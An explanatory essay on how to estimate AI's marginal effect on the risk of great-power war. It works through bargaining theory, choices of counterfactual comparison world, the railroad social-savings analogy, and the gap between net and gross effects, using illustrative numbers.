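# Does AI Raise or Lower the Risk of Great-Power War, and Compared with What?

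## What does it mean to say that AI changes the risk of great-power war?

A great-power war is direct, large-scale fighting between states with global reach, today chiefly the United States, China and Russia. The Second World War killed about 66 million people, according to *Great power conflict*, a research profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. A new great-power war could be worse, because the world's arsenals now hold around 10,000 nuclear warheads. Artificial intelligence (AI) matters here because the same states are building it into their armed forces and competing to lead in it. Many writers on security conclude that AI raises the risk of war. A typical example, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), argues that no government will hand the launch decision to a machine, but that AI still makes humans more likely to start a nuclear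 war, through arms racing, miscalculation and weapons that leave leaders only minutes to respond.

To call a war "more likely" is to compare two worlds, and only one of them appears in the claim: the world in which AI develops as people now expect. The other is a counterfactual, a world that does not exist but might have. It could be a world without AI, or one in which AI advances more slowly, and the answer can change with the choice. Whichever counterfactual a writer picks is the comparison world. AI's marginal contribution to the risk is then a subtraction:

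marginal contribution = probability of war in the expected world − probability of war in the comparison world

Both probabilities must refer to the same period and the same kind of war. In June 2023, for example, forecasters on Metaculus, a platform that pools many people's predictions, put the chance of a war between the United States and China before 2035 at 17%. Suppose they were right about the expected world. AI then adds three percentage points if the chance in a world without AI was 14%, but removes four if it was 21%, so the forecast alone does not show whether AI's marginal contribution is positive or negative. A long list of ways AI could start a war does not settle this either, because any wars that AI prevents must be subtracted.

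The length of the period matters partly because risk accumulates over time. Historians count about two great-power wars a century over the past 500 years, or roughly 2% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one such war would be about 18% over ten years and close to 80% over 77. The period can also determine whether AI raises or lowers the risk. In her chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps places the main danger in the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks), when neither rival can tell how far ahead the other is. She argues that AGI, once it arrives, could improve prediction and reduce misunderstanding. If she is right, AI might raise the risk of war over the next five years and lower it over the next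 thirty.

"War" also needs a careful definition. There is no standard list of great powers, and 80,000 Hours includes India. Its profile uses a common threshold for war, 1,000 battle deaths in a year, and gives about a 30% chance of a war at least that large between great powers before 2050. In March 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave a 20% chance of a "World War III" with more than 10 million deaths before 2050. A naval battle over Taiwan that killed 5,000 sailors would meet the first definition but fall far short of the second. These forecasts are too old to serve as current odds, but they show how much the estimate depends on the definition.

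*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) distinguishes civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a lesser one from great-power wars. It cites a count of 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since the series began in 1946. AI could make these smaller wars more common without changing the risk of great-power war, or it could raise that risk indirectly if great powers back opposite sides and fail to contain the fighting. AI could also make great-power wars rarer but deadlier, so a lower probability of war would not prove that AI reduces the expected number of deaths.

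### Why states fight when fighting is costly

How AI might change the chance of war depends on what causes war. The most widely used account comes from the political scientist James Fearon. His *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) points out that wars destroy lives and wealth, and that both sides know this beforehand. Whatever division of territory or influence a war ends in, both sides would have done better to agree on it without fighting. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides failed to settle, not just why their interests conflicted.

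Fearon's model has two states, A and B, in dispute over a prize worth 1. A settlement gives A a share x and B the rest, 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and the war costs A an amount c<sub>A</sub> and B an amount c<sub>B</sub>, in the same units as the prize. War is worth p − c<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub> to B. A therefore prefers a settlement to war if x is more than p − c<sub>A</sub>, and B prefers one if x is less than p + c<sub>B</sub>. The settlements between those two numbers, which both sides prefer to fighting, are called the bargaining range.

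Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would do each side damage worth 0.1 of the prize. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B, so B will concede up to 0.7 to avoid it. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both sides.

The width of the range is the sum of the two sides' costs, here 0.2, and does not depend on who is stronger. If a new weapon raised A's chance of victory to 0.8, the range would move to between 0.7 and 0.9. A could demand more, but there would be just as much room for a deal. An argument that AI will lead to war by strengthening one side is therefore incomplete. If autonomous weapons instead halved the cost of war to each side, the range in the original example would shrink to between 0.55 and 0.65, and a smaller bargaining mistake would be enough to put a demand outside it.

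The result assumes that the states would not rather gamble everything than accept a sure share, and that they can divide the prize. Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy place, look indivisible. Fearon doubts that indivisibility explains many wars, since states can usually pay each other or trade one issue for another, and Powell (2006) argues that the remaining cases are really failures of commitment.

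### Why bargaining fails

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states fail to settle within the bargaining range. One is private information, which is what a state knows about its own strength or resolve that its rival does not. Suppose that A still puts its chance of winning at 0.6, but B, knowing something about its forces that A does not, puts its own chance at 0.7. A insists on at least 0.5 of the prize and B on at least 0.6, so no split satisfies both.

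Private information causes wars only because states have reasons not to share it. A state gains in bargaining by exaggerating its strength or its will to fight, so its rival discounts what it says. Sometimes a state gains by hiding its strength instead. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders believed that they could almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff rated his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. The Japanese government was willing to compromise, but it could not correct the Russians' mistake. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and a convincing explanation of how Japan planned to win would have made a Japanese victory less likely.

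War can also happen when the two sides agree about their relative strength but one is unsure of the other's resolve. In the example, suppose A does not know whether war would cost B 0.1 or 0.3. B would accept a demand for 0.7 in either case, but would accept a demand for 0.9 only if its cost is 0.3. Otherwise it would fight, and war is worth 0.5 to A. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B's cost is high, the larger demand is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 on average, more than the safe 0.7. A therefore makes the larger demand and accepts a 40% chance of a war that neither side wants. B can say that it is willing to fight, but a less resolved state could easily say the same. Mobilising troops is more convincing, largely because it creates a real danger of war.

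The other main reason is a commitment problem: a state cannot bind itself not to exploit greater power later. This can cause war even when both sides are fully informed. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.6 this year and 0.8 from next year on. Fighting would leave each side worse off by a tenth of the prize's total value over time, whoever wins, and each state values any year's holdings at nine tenths of the previous year's. From next year A can demand 0.9 of the prize, since B would do no better by fighting. To keep the peace now, A can offer B at most the entire prize for this year. That year is worth 0.1 of the total to B, and its tenth of the prize in all later years is worth another 0.09, so peace brings B 0.19. Fighting at once brings it 0.3. B therefore attacks, even though both would do better with a permanent split that gave A 0.6, because nobody can hold A to that split.

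Fearon stresses that B fears the peace it would have to accept once A has grown stronger, and need not fear a future attack. He quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's judgement that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war of this kind.

Fearon deliberately considers only rational leaders who act for their states, but not all leaders fit that description. Misperception is a separate cause of war, because leaders with the same facts can still misjudge a rival or a weapon. Before 1914, many believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, and four years of trench warfare proved them wrong. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* argues that aggressors often start wars with a theory of quick and easy victory based on a new technology, and that AI could be the next such technology. In principle, sharing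 information solves the problem of private information, but it does much less to correct wishful thinking.

A great-power war could also start by accident. On 27 October 1962, near the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American reconnaissance pilot lost his way near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters carrying nuclear weapons took off to protect him. He turned back in time. Most wars have not begun by accident, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, but nuclear weapons leave governments little time to explain a mistake.

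None of these four causes makes war certain. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If so, AI can only change the probability of war, and a single war or a decade of peace would be little evidence of whether AI raises or lowers it.

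### Strategic stability and second-strike forces

A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate, such as missiles on submarines at sea. In an all-out war against a rival with such a force, a state would lose more than it could gain. In Fearon's model, when that is true of both sides, each would do better to accept any possible division of what they dispute than to fight.

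The protection weakens if one side thinks it can destroy the other's weapons first. In the example with costs of 0.1, suppose A's chance of winning is 0.65 if A strikes first and 0.55 if B does. A now needs at least 0.55 of the prize to accept peace, and B will concede at most 0.65. The advantage of striking first has halved the range of agreements both sides would accept. If the chances are 0.7 and 0.5, the range disappears and no agreement is self-enforcing. Fearon doubts that this extreme case has occurred, even in 1914. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range and so make other problems more likely to lead to war.

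Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that this condition does not rule out war. States may still choose to fight over something they regard as vital, but not merely because waiting seems more dangerous. Stability depends as much on what leaders believe as on what the weapons can do. In the collection on the AGI race, Fearon argues that even AGI is unlikely to make a disarming first strike reliable, while the political scientist Karl Mueller warns that fear of a rival's coming breakthrough could provoke an attack anyway.

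### AI could push either way

AI could act on each of these causes in either direction. It could add to private information because analysts can count ships and warheads but, as AI Frontiers observes, have no good way to estimate what a rival's AI would do in battle. It could also reduce private information by sifting satellite images and intercepted signals to reveal forces that a rival now keeps hidden. Commitment problems could grow if AI shifts power suddenly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes how even a state with benign intentions might fail to convince others that those intentions would last once it had overwhelming superiority. Yet AI could also help inspectors check that a rival is keeping to an agreement, which would make some promises easier to believe. A leader might wrongly believe that AI guarantees a quick victory, or might drop a bad war plan after an AI-assisted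 forecast exposed its flaws.

Horowitz gives arguments on both sides about accidents and second-strike forces. An early-warning algorithm would have to learn from simulated attacks because data on real ones is lacking, and officers who trusted it too much might not catch its errors. But faster detection of a launch could give leaders more time to think. AI-linked sensors might help to track missile submarines, though the physics of underwater communication makes this hard. Uncrewed vessels or aircraft that stay out for months could make a small nuclear force harder to destroy, but with some loss of human control. Horowitz considers the use of AI in nuclear systems too recent to assess empirically which effects are larger.

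## Which world should AI be compared with?

To estimate how much AI changes the risk of war, a forecaster has to describe the comparison world in enough detail to estimate the risk there. "A world without AI" is too vague, since it could mean that nobody ever got the technology to work or that research stops tomorrow. Each of the six worlds below leaves out something different and is relevant to a different decision.

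### Six comparison worlds

In the most drastic comparison world, nobody ever develops machine learning, the methods by which computers learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. That world lacks language models, modern image recognition and most autonomous drones, but it still has satellites, guided missiles, autopilots, the internet and nuclear arsenals. Machine learning research goes back to the 1950s, so the comparison also needs a date when this world diverges from the real one. A reasonable choice is 2012, when a neural network beat older methods of image recognition by a wide margin and the current boom began. No government can choose this world now, but it helps in judging how much of today's risk of war to attribute to AI, and so how much attention AI deserves relative to older causes such as territorial disputes.

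One comparison is with a world in which AI stops improving after December 2026. Existing models would continue to spread. Armed forces adopt new technology slowly and would keep finding uses for these models for years, so military use of AI would continue to change. This comparison suits a proposal to stop training more capable models. It also shows how much of the danger, if any, comes from later improvements.

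If AI instead advances more slowly everywhere, its capabilities are delayed but not permanently prevented. Suppose every capability arrives three years later in every country, so that rivals reach it in the same order and with the same gaps between them. If AGI would otherwise arrive at the start of 2032, it now arrives at the start of 2035, and the ten years from 2027 to 2036 include two years with AGI instead of five. Some of the difference in risk over those ten years would come from postponing AGI's effects. A government would want this comparison before signing an international agreement to limit the pace of development, such as a cap on the computing power used in training.

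*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes a similar comparison, but with science sped up by a year. Faster science brings a dangerous period forward, so humanity spends an additional year in it, but better science might also permanently lower the annual risk of extinction. On the paper's figures, the gain outweighs the loss only if the annual risk falls by more than about 2% of its previous level, and the calculation does not establish whether it would.

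An AI slowdown in one country changes the balance between rivals as well as the pace of progress. A world in which American progress slows while China's continues has different risks from a world in which the reverse happens. These comparisons matter for judging domestic regulation, a pause that one government adopts alone, and export controls intended to slow a rival.

Another possible comparison is a world with today's kind of AI but no AGI. Unlike in a freeze, specialised systems keep improving, so drones navigate better and software reads satellite images faster. A ban on building AGI would aim for this world, though it is hard to define what counts as AGI when general-purpose models already do such a wide range of work. We must also specify what leaders believe in this world, because the danger that Kreps sees in the years before AGI would remain if AGI never came but governments still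 feared that a rival was about to build it.

The last candidate is a world where AI is barred from military use. Militaries don't use it in weapons, intelligence analysis or war planning, but civilian AI remains, along with the economic growth it brings and the engineers who could quickly adapt it for military use. Civilian and military uses are hard to separate, since a company that finds cargo ships in satellite photographs for insurers can also find warships. This comparison is relevant to deciding whether to adopt an arms control treaty, or a narrower rule such as a ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions. A government weighing such a treaty should assume that the comparison world includes some cheating.

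### How scholars discipline counterfactuals

Many historians distrust counterfactuals. A.J.P. Taylor wrote that a historian should never speculate about what did not happen. Yet his own judgment of the preventive wars of 1848 to 1918 implies that the attackers might have kept the peace if they had not feared decline.

Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that researchers cannot avoid counterfactual claims. Without an experiment, they have two ways to check whether one thing caused another. They can compare real cases in which the supposed cause was present with real cases in which it was absent, or they can imagine the case at hand without the cause. Even a statistical comparison of real cases rests on the counterfactual assumption that the other influences on the outcome would not have differed systematically if the cause had taken a different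 value. For AI and great-power war, there are very few real cases to compare. There is only one world, AI reached all the great powers within a few years, and a comparison of the years before and after would mix AI's effect with everything else that changed.

An imagined case rests on established principles and known facts that do not depend on the claim being tested. Fearon illustrates this with the First World War. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera blames the war on a "cult of the offensive", European leaders' belief that attackers had a great advantage. He reasons that if these leaders had understood how strong the defence was, they would have felt less pressure to mobilise first and would have had time to correct mistakes. The quarrel between Austria and Serbia would then probably have stayed small. Scott Sagan objects that other conditions in 1914 would also have changed. Armies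 built only for defence could not have made credible threats on behalf of their allies, which could also have led to war.

Sagan's objection concerns cotenability, the philosophers' term for whether the facts a counterfactual leaves unchanged could still hold after the change it makes. A writer who removes AI from the world but keeps the present rivalry between the United States and China has to ask whether the rivalry would have taken its present form without AI. By Fearon's standard, a critic of the counterfactual has to name the other things that would have been different and explain how they would have affected the risk of war. Some people think machine learning was inevitable once computers became cheap, and they may be right, but that is not enough to meet Fearon's standard.

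He expects small causes, such as a particular policy decision, to pass this test more easily than large ones such as nationalism. Leaders often considered several options, and a historian can sometimes imagine a different choice without changing much else. By this test, a modest slowdown in AI is a better comparison than a world without machine learning. PoliSciData's *When History Misleads* summarises a related statistical problem raised by the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng. When a counterfactual lies far from anything in the data, the answer can depend mostly on the researcher's choice of model.

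In their 1996 collection *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for a good counterfactual. It should specify the cause and the effect, and its assumptions should be consistent with one another and with the change it makes. It should alter as few well-established facts as possible, which they call the minimal-rewrite rule. Its reasoning should fit accepted theory and known statistical patterns, and it should have implications that researchers can test against other evidence. A freeze in December 2026 does well by the minimal-rewrite rule because it rewrites no history, whereas removing machine learning from 2012 onward rewrites fourteen years.

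In *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, Virmajoki (2020) accepts the rule as practical advice, since a far-fetched scenario is hard to judge with no similar cases to go by, but denies that it always applies. In his view, if a war would not have happened without some factor, that factor helps to explain the war, however strange a world without that factor would be.

He also shows why it can matter how a factor disappears. If he has no oatmeal because he did not go shopping, he probably has no bread either, but if his children ate the oatmeal, he can still have bread for breakfast. Similarly, machine learning could be missing because computer chips stayed slow, but then smartphones and cheap drones would be missing too. A world where chips improved as they did but the learning methods failed is better for isolating the effect of AI, because fewer other technologies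 are missing from it.

Tetlock and Belkin worried that scholars from each school of thought could produce counterfactuals to suit their own theory. Scholars who think that shifts in power cause wars will imagine a different world without AI than scholars who blame misperception. Virmajoki is less worried, and suggests mapping the different histories that competing theories allow. A forecaster following this approach would estimate the risk of war in the comparison world under several theories and report the range.

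### Canals instead of railroads

In the 1960s the economic historian Robert Fogel tried to estimate how the American economy would have fared without railroads. Historians generally assumed that railroads had been essential to American growth, partly because they had spread everywhere. Fogel argued that a technology can take over a market while adding little to growth. If railroads had been only slightly cheaper than the alternatives and otherwise equivalent, shippers would still have switched to them. By the same reasoning, the fact that every major army is buying AI is weak evidence that AI changes the risk of war by much.

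Fogel measured the "social saving" of the railroads, which *Social savings* (Leunig, 2010) defines as the extra amount society would have had to pay to do the same things without the new technology. For railroads in 1890, that meant the added cost of moving the same goods between the same places by other means. The saving came to more than a third of national income if horse-drawn wagons were the only alternative, but the saving on farm products shipped between regions was about 1% if canals were available. Both calculations were for the same railroads and differed only in the comparison world.

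Fogel then turned to shorter journeys within regions, where he had to allow for more adaptation. Some farmland was in use only because a railroad ran near it. Pricing its crops as if wagons had carried them could value the railroad at more than the crops themselves. His adjusted estimates therefore assume that, without railroads, farmers would have abandoned some remote land, local authorities would have improved more roads, and engineers would have dug 37 more canals totaling 5,000 miles. Fogel worked out the canals' routes and gradients from detailed maps. Depending on which adjustments he included, the railroad's saving on farm shipments within regions fell as low as 0.8% of gross national product. Without the adjustments, he estimated the saving on all freight at no more than 4.7%.

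Leunig recounts several criticisms of Fogel's comparison world. Peter McClelland doubted that anyone could know what canals would have cost with so much more traffic. They might have become congested, or larger boats might have made them cheaper. Paul David argued that cheap transport let other industries grow and cut their own costs, and that counting this could multiply the estimated benefit of railroads tenfold, though he gave no examples of such industries. Leunig gives the example of Sears, a mail-order company that canals would have served badly and whose 1897 catalogue ran to 786 pages. Boyd and Walton made the opposite complaint, that holding traffic constant exaggerates the loss, because people would have shipped and travelled less at higher prices. Fogel later agreed and estimated that a more realistic response to prices would reduce his agricultural figure by 28%. *Reassessing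 Railroads and Growth* (Swisher, 2017) goes further by letting the whole transport network adapt to the absence of railroads.

Without machine learning, conventional software and human analysts would do some of the same work, as canals would have done without railways in Fogel's study. Intelligence agencies would hire more people to study satellite photographs, and programmers would write rules for recognising a missile launch by hand. Other work would stop, like the farming on Fogel's remote land, because it is worth doing only when a machine can do it cheaply. For example, nobody would pay enough analysts to watch every road in a large country every hour. A forecaster who removes AI without considering what would replace it makes the same mistake as someone who assumes that, without railways, all freight would have gone by wagon.

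The railroad studies also suggest that AI's effect might be largest where the alternatives are poor. Albert Fishlow found that the main trunk lines accounted for only 8% of the total saving, because they followed routes that already had good water transport. The most valuable lines replaced expensive wagons. A language model that drafts reports for staff officers may be the most visible military use of AI but change little, since the officers could write the reports themselves. AI that tracks thousands of moving objects at once could matter more, because it has no comparable substitute.

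The analogy fails in one important respect. Fogel wanted to show that railroads were not indispensable, so he could use an estimate that exaggerated their value. If even that estimate was small, the true value was smaller. A forecaster of war can't do the same, because leaving out AI's substitutes could bias the comparison in either direction. Human analysts miss things and hand-written software raises false alarms, so ignoring those risks could make the no-AI world look too safe. But the analysts would also provide some of the warning that AI provides now, and ignoring that could make it look too dangerous.

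Adaptation can also be predicted only to a limited extent. The philosopher Jon Elster thought it nonsensical to speculate that Americans without railroads would have invented the petrol engine sooner. A theory good enough to predict that, he argued, would also explain why they had to invent railroads when they did. Anyone who imagines a world without neural networks and supposes that researchers would have reached the same abilities another way by 2020 faces the same difficulty. It is safer to rely on substitutes that already existed.

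### What AI has already changed

A world without AI would differ from ours in more than weapons, because AI has already changed relations between the great powers. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Without machine learning, it would have had no reason for much of that policy. It would still have had some technology controls, because it restricted sales to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2019 for reasons that had little to do with AI.

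Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, including most of those that AI developers use. Without AI these factories would be less valuable, but phones and ordinary computers would still need their chips, and China's claim to the island is far older than the chip industry. It is hard to tell whether the value AI adds to the factories raises or lowers the risk of war. It gives the United States a stronger reason to defend Taiwan and China a stronger reason to want it, but both also have a reason to avoid a war that could destroy the factories.

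Fogel's question also applies to defence spending. If governments could not buy autonomous drones, they might buy more missiles and ships, or they might spend less. Some of the recent growth in military budgets would have happened without AI, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 frightened its neighbours into rearming.

A forecaster can let such knock-on effects vary or hold them fixed, and Virmajoki regards both as legitimate as long as writers say which approach they are using. For example, a historian asking what would have happened to Finland without the Winter War of 1939–40 can let Finland's later alliance with Germany change too, or can hold it fixed. A forecaster who lets everything respond to AI estimates its total effect, including the quarrel over chips. Holding the export controls and Taiwan's importance at their present level isolates AI's direct effect on intelligence,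 weapons and decisions. The direct effect might lower the risk of war while the total effect raises it, so two writers who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether AI makes war more likely.

Even a freeze in AI progress would change some of the policies around AI. Chip controls, factories and budgets would all start at their present level. But if governments knew that AI would improve no further, the most advanced chips would matter less to them, and part of the reason for the controls would disappear.

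### One expected world and four answers

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a general formula for this kind of subtraction in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He calls something a risk factor if it makes such a catastrophe more likely or weakens the response to one, whether or not it could cause one directly. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) applies the idea to AI. For a catastrophe X and a factor whose level is f, Ord's measure is:

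contribution = P(X | f at its status quo level) − P(X | f at its minimum)

Ord's main example is great-power war. He puts the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six, and guesses that it would be about a tenth lower if people knew that the great powers would not fight each other in that time. That is a reduction of about 1.7 percentage points, which he thinks is more than all natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, contribute together.

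The same formula works with great-power war as the outcome and AI as the factor, but the minimum could then mean either no AI at all or the least AI that anyone could still bring about. The choice can make a large difference. Suppose, as an invented example, that the risk of a great-power war over some period is 12% in the expected world, and that a forecaster has estimated the risk in four comparison worlds.

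| Comparison world | Risk of war there | AI's marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning never developed | 9% | +3 points |
| AI frozen at its December 2026 level | 11% | +1 point |
| AI slower everywhere | 12.5% | −0.5 points |
| AI slower in one country | 15% | −3 points |

All four answers can be correct at once. The subtraction in the last two rows gives the effect of AI arriving at the expected pace instead of a slower one, which is easy to mistake for the effect of having AI at all.

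The first two rows also show that, of the three points AI adds compared with a world that never had it, two come from AI as it stood in December 2026, including its later spread, and one comes from further progress. Even a perfect freeze would therefore remove only a third of AI's contribution.

In the third row, the risk is higher than in the expected world, although there is less AI. This could happen if the slower world spent more of the period in a tense race towards AGI. The risk rises from 9% with no AI to 11% with frozen AI and 12.5% with slower AI, then falls to 12% with AI at the expected pace. Ord allows for variables that raise risk over part of their range and lower it over another part, and treats them as more complicated than ordinary risk factors. With such a variable, we can't assume that half the reduction in AI brings half the benefit.

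A government that acted on the first row alone could do harm. Because AI adds three points to the risk, it would slow down its own laboratories, and this would raise the risk from 12% to 15%. A worldwide freeze would lower the risk to 11%, but only if other countries took part. Suppose that a failed attempt at a freeze leaves one country slower than its rivals, with a 15% risk. If the attempt has a 75% chance of success, the average risk is 0.75 × 11% + 0.25 × 15% = 12%, the same as with no attempt. The attempt would reduce the risk only if its chance of success were above 75%.

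### Is "no AI" the natural baseline?

There is a good case for comparing a world with AI to a world without it. When people say that AI makes war more likely, most of them probably mean this comparison, while the other comparisons answer questions about policy. Measuring each cause against its absence also lets researchers compare how much risk nationalism, nuclear weapons and AI each contribute, as Ord does for existential risks, although the separate contributions may not add up to the total when the causes interact.

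A fixed baseline is also harder to manipulate. The political scientist Jack Levy notes that leaders defend their policies by stressing how disastrous the alternatives would have been. An AI company that wants to avoid regulation could compare the expected world with one in which only its own country slows down, while an opponent could compare it with the world without AI. In the example, the company would report −3 and the opponent +3.

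The no-AI world is the hardest of the six to estimate. It changes the most history and requires the most guesses about what would have replaced AI, so the estimate depends heavily on the forecaster's theory of war. Suppose the real-world risk is 12%, and estimates for the no-AI world range from 6% to 14% depending on the theory. AI's contribution then lies between −2 and +6 points, so it could either lower or raise the risk. The frozen world shares all its history with the real one up to December 2026, so the same theories might give estimates of 10.5% to 11.5%. AI's contribution would be smaller, between +0.5 and +1.5 points, but clearly positive.

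The stronger objection is that nobody can act on the answer. The methods are public and existing models are in use worldwide. A finding that AI has raised the risk of war by three percentage points since 2012 may be true and may justify more work on preventing war, but it gives no reason to choose any particular treaty, ban or subsidy.

Comparison worlds that someone could bring about have weaknesses too. Each policy gives a different one, and which policies are possible depends on who is choosing. A president can slow down one country's laboratories, but a worldwide slowdown needs rivals to agree. These comparisons also leave out harm already done. If AI had doubled the risk of war by 2026 and later progress added nothing, a comparison with a world where AI was frozen at its 2026 level would put AI's contribution to the risk at zero.

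The right comparison for judging AI's historical effect is a world without machine learning, though any estimate should come with a wide range. To make a decision, a government should compare the world it expects if it does nothing with the world it expects if it acts, including the chance that others do not follow. It may need more than one such comparison. In the example, the risk is 15% if one country slows down alone and 12.5% if every country does, so once a government has decided to slow down, persuading its rivals to do the same lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points.

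## How is AI's net effect defined, and can it be measured?

AI's net effect on the risk of war is its marginal contribution, with one condition added:

net effect = P(war if AI is set to the expected path) − P(war if AI is set to the comparison path)

P stands for probability, and the word "set" adds the condition that someone changes the course of AI and, at first, nothing else, much as an experimenter gives a drug to patients chosen at random. AI's effect includes the knock-on effects of that change, but not events that might have caused AI to take a different course.

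### Wars caused and wars prevented

Imagine 1,000 pairs of worlds. The two worlds in each pair start out identical, down to the leaders' tempers and the weather, but one has AI and the other does not. Suppose that they turn out as follows:

| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| War in both worlds | 70 |
| War only in the world with AI | 40 |
| War only in the world without AI | 30 |
| War in neither world | 860 |

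Suppose war breaks out in 110 of 1,000 hypothetical worlds with AI, and in 100 of the same worlds without it. AI would then raise the risk of war from 10% to 11%, a net effect of +1 percentage point. If AI causes war in 40 of those worlds and prevents it in 30, the gross effect, which counts only the wars AI causes, is 4 points.

A forecaster who adds up the probabilities of the different ways AI could start a war is estimating something close to the gross effect, which in this example is four times the net effect. If AI prevented 50 wars instead of 30, the net effect would be −1 point, but the forecaster's total would still be 4 points.

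The number of wars on such a list can even exceed the gross effect, because AI may start some of the 70 wars that happen in both worlds. For example, a false alarm from an algorithm might start a war over Taiwan in 2031, while in the paired world without AI a collision at sea starts one in 2032. A historian in the first world could correctly trace the war to AI, even though a war would have happened without it.

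The gross effect is still worth knowing, because how governments use AI could matter even if its net effect is near zero. If governments could keep every use of AI that prevents wars and give up every use that causes them, only the 70 wars common to both worlds would remain, and the risk would be 7%, compared with 10% in a world without AI. That is a best case, since a single system may do both. For example, software that reassures one government by finding a rival's missiles could help another government plan to destroy them.

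Nobody can observe the gross effect directly, because nobody sees both worlds in a pair. Even if researchers could run 1,000 worlds with AI and another 1,000 without it, they would learn only that war occurs in 11% of the worlds with AI and 10% of those without. Let b be the percentage of pairs with war in both worlds. AI then causes a war in 11 − b percent of pairs and prevents one in 10 − b percent. Neither figure can be negative, so b lies between 0 and 10. The totals are therefore compatible with AI causing a war in 1% to 11% of pairs and preventing one in 0% to 10%.

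To narrow that range, researchers need an assumption about how AI affects the risk of war. The simplest is that AI never prevents a war, which makes the gross effect equal to the net effect of 1 point. But whether AI prevents wars is a large part of what they are trying to find out.

### How AI's effect depends on rivalry

AI may do more harm in some conditions than in others. Suppose that the risk of war depends on AI and on whether the great powers are sharp rivals:

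| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without sharp rivalry | 5% | 6% |
| With sharp rivalry | 10% | 15% |

AI adds 1 point to the risk when relations are calm and 5 points when they are hostile. This could happen if, for example, friendly governments told each other what their systems could do and hostile ones kept it secret.

Rivalry likewise adds 5 points without AI and 9 with it. In a world with both, removing AI would lower the risk by 5 points and removing the rivalry would lower it by 9. Those reductions add up to 14 points, but AI and rivalry together raise the risk by only 10, from 5% to 15%. The sum counts 4 points twice because they arise only when both are present, so removing either one eliminates them. Anyone who ranks causes of war by how much risk each "contributes" will run into this problem.

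A single figure for AI's effect on the risk of war has to average over the conditions AI might meet. Suppose the risk without AI is 10% under sharp rivalry and 5% otherwise, and AI raises these to 15% and 6%. If there is a 70% chance of sharp rivalry, AI adds an average of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8 percentage points. But AI may also make rivalry more likely. If the chance of sharp rivalry would be only 50% without AI, the risk of war is 7.5% without AI and 12.3% with it, a difference of 4.8 points. An analyst who held the chance of sharp rivalry at 70% would miss the additional point that comes from AI making rivalry more likely.

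The same kind of dependence can cause disputes about a single weapon. In *Future-Proofing U.S. Nuclear Policy*, Nelson and Kvaratskhelia (2026) studied a nuclear-armed cruise missile that the United States plans to put on attack submarines. Supporters expect it to deter limited nuclear attacks, while critics expect it to add little military value and make it harder for an adversary to tell conventional operations at sea from nuclear ones. Nelson and Kvaratskhelia argue that the two camps disagree mainly because they expect future crises to unfold differently, and less because data are missing. They therefore assess the missile in four versions of the mid-2030s, which differ in how other countries perceive American nuclear policy and in how fast technology changes. AI has far more military uses than one missile, so a single number for its effect averages over even more situations.

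### Why a forecast about slow AI is not the effect of slowing it

The difference between forecasters' estimates of the chance of war if AI progress is fast and if it is slow is not a reliable measure of AI's net effect, because war can itself slow AI. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of possible topics for forecasters, gives the example of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which could cut off the supply of advanced chips. Good forecasters will consider this possibility when they estimate the chance of war given slow AI, so part of the difference will reflect war's effect on AI.

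Suppose there are 1,000 possible futures, and AI has no effect on war in any of them. In 50, a crisis over Taiwan cuts off the supply of chips. AI is slow in all 50, and 20 of them end in a great-power war. In another 150, AI is slow because the research proves difficult, and 12 of these (8%) have a war. AI is fast in the other 800, and 64 of these (also 8%) have a war. In total, AI is slow in 200 futures, and 32 of them have a war. The correct forecast is therefore a 16% chance of war if AI is slow and 8% if it is fast. But a government that slowed AI on purpose would not change the risk of war, because the difference between the two forecasts comes entirely from the Taiwan crises.

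The error can also go the other way. If a treaty between the United States and China slowed AI progress, the good relations that made the treaty possible would also make war less likely, and slow AI progress would look safer than it is. Forecasters could try to correct for this by comparing only futures with the same crises and state of relations, but they would have to think of every factor that affects both AI progress and the risk of war.

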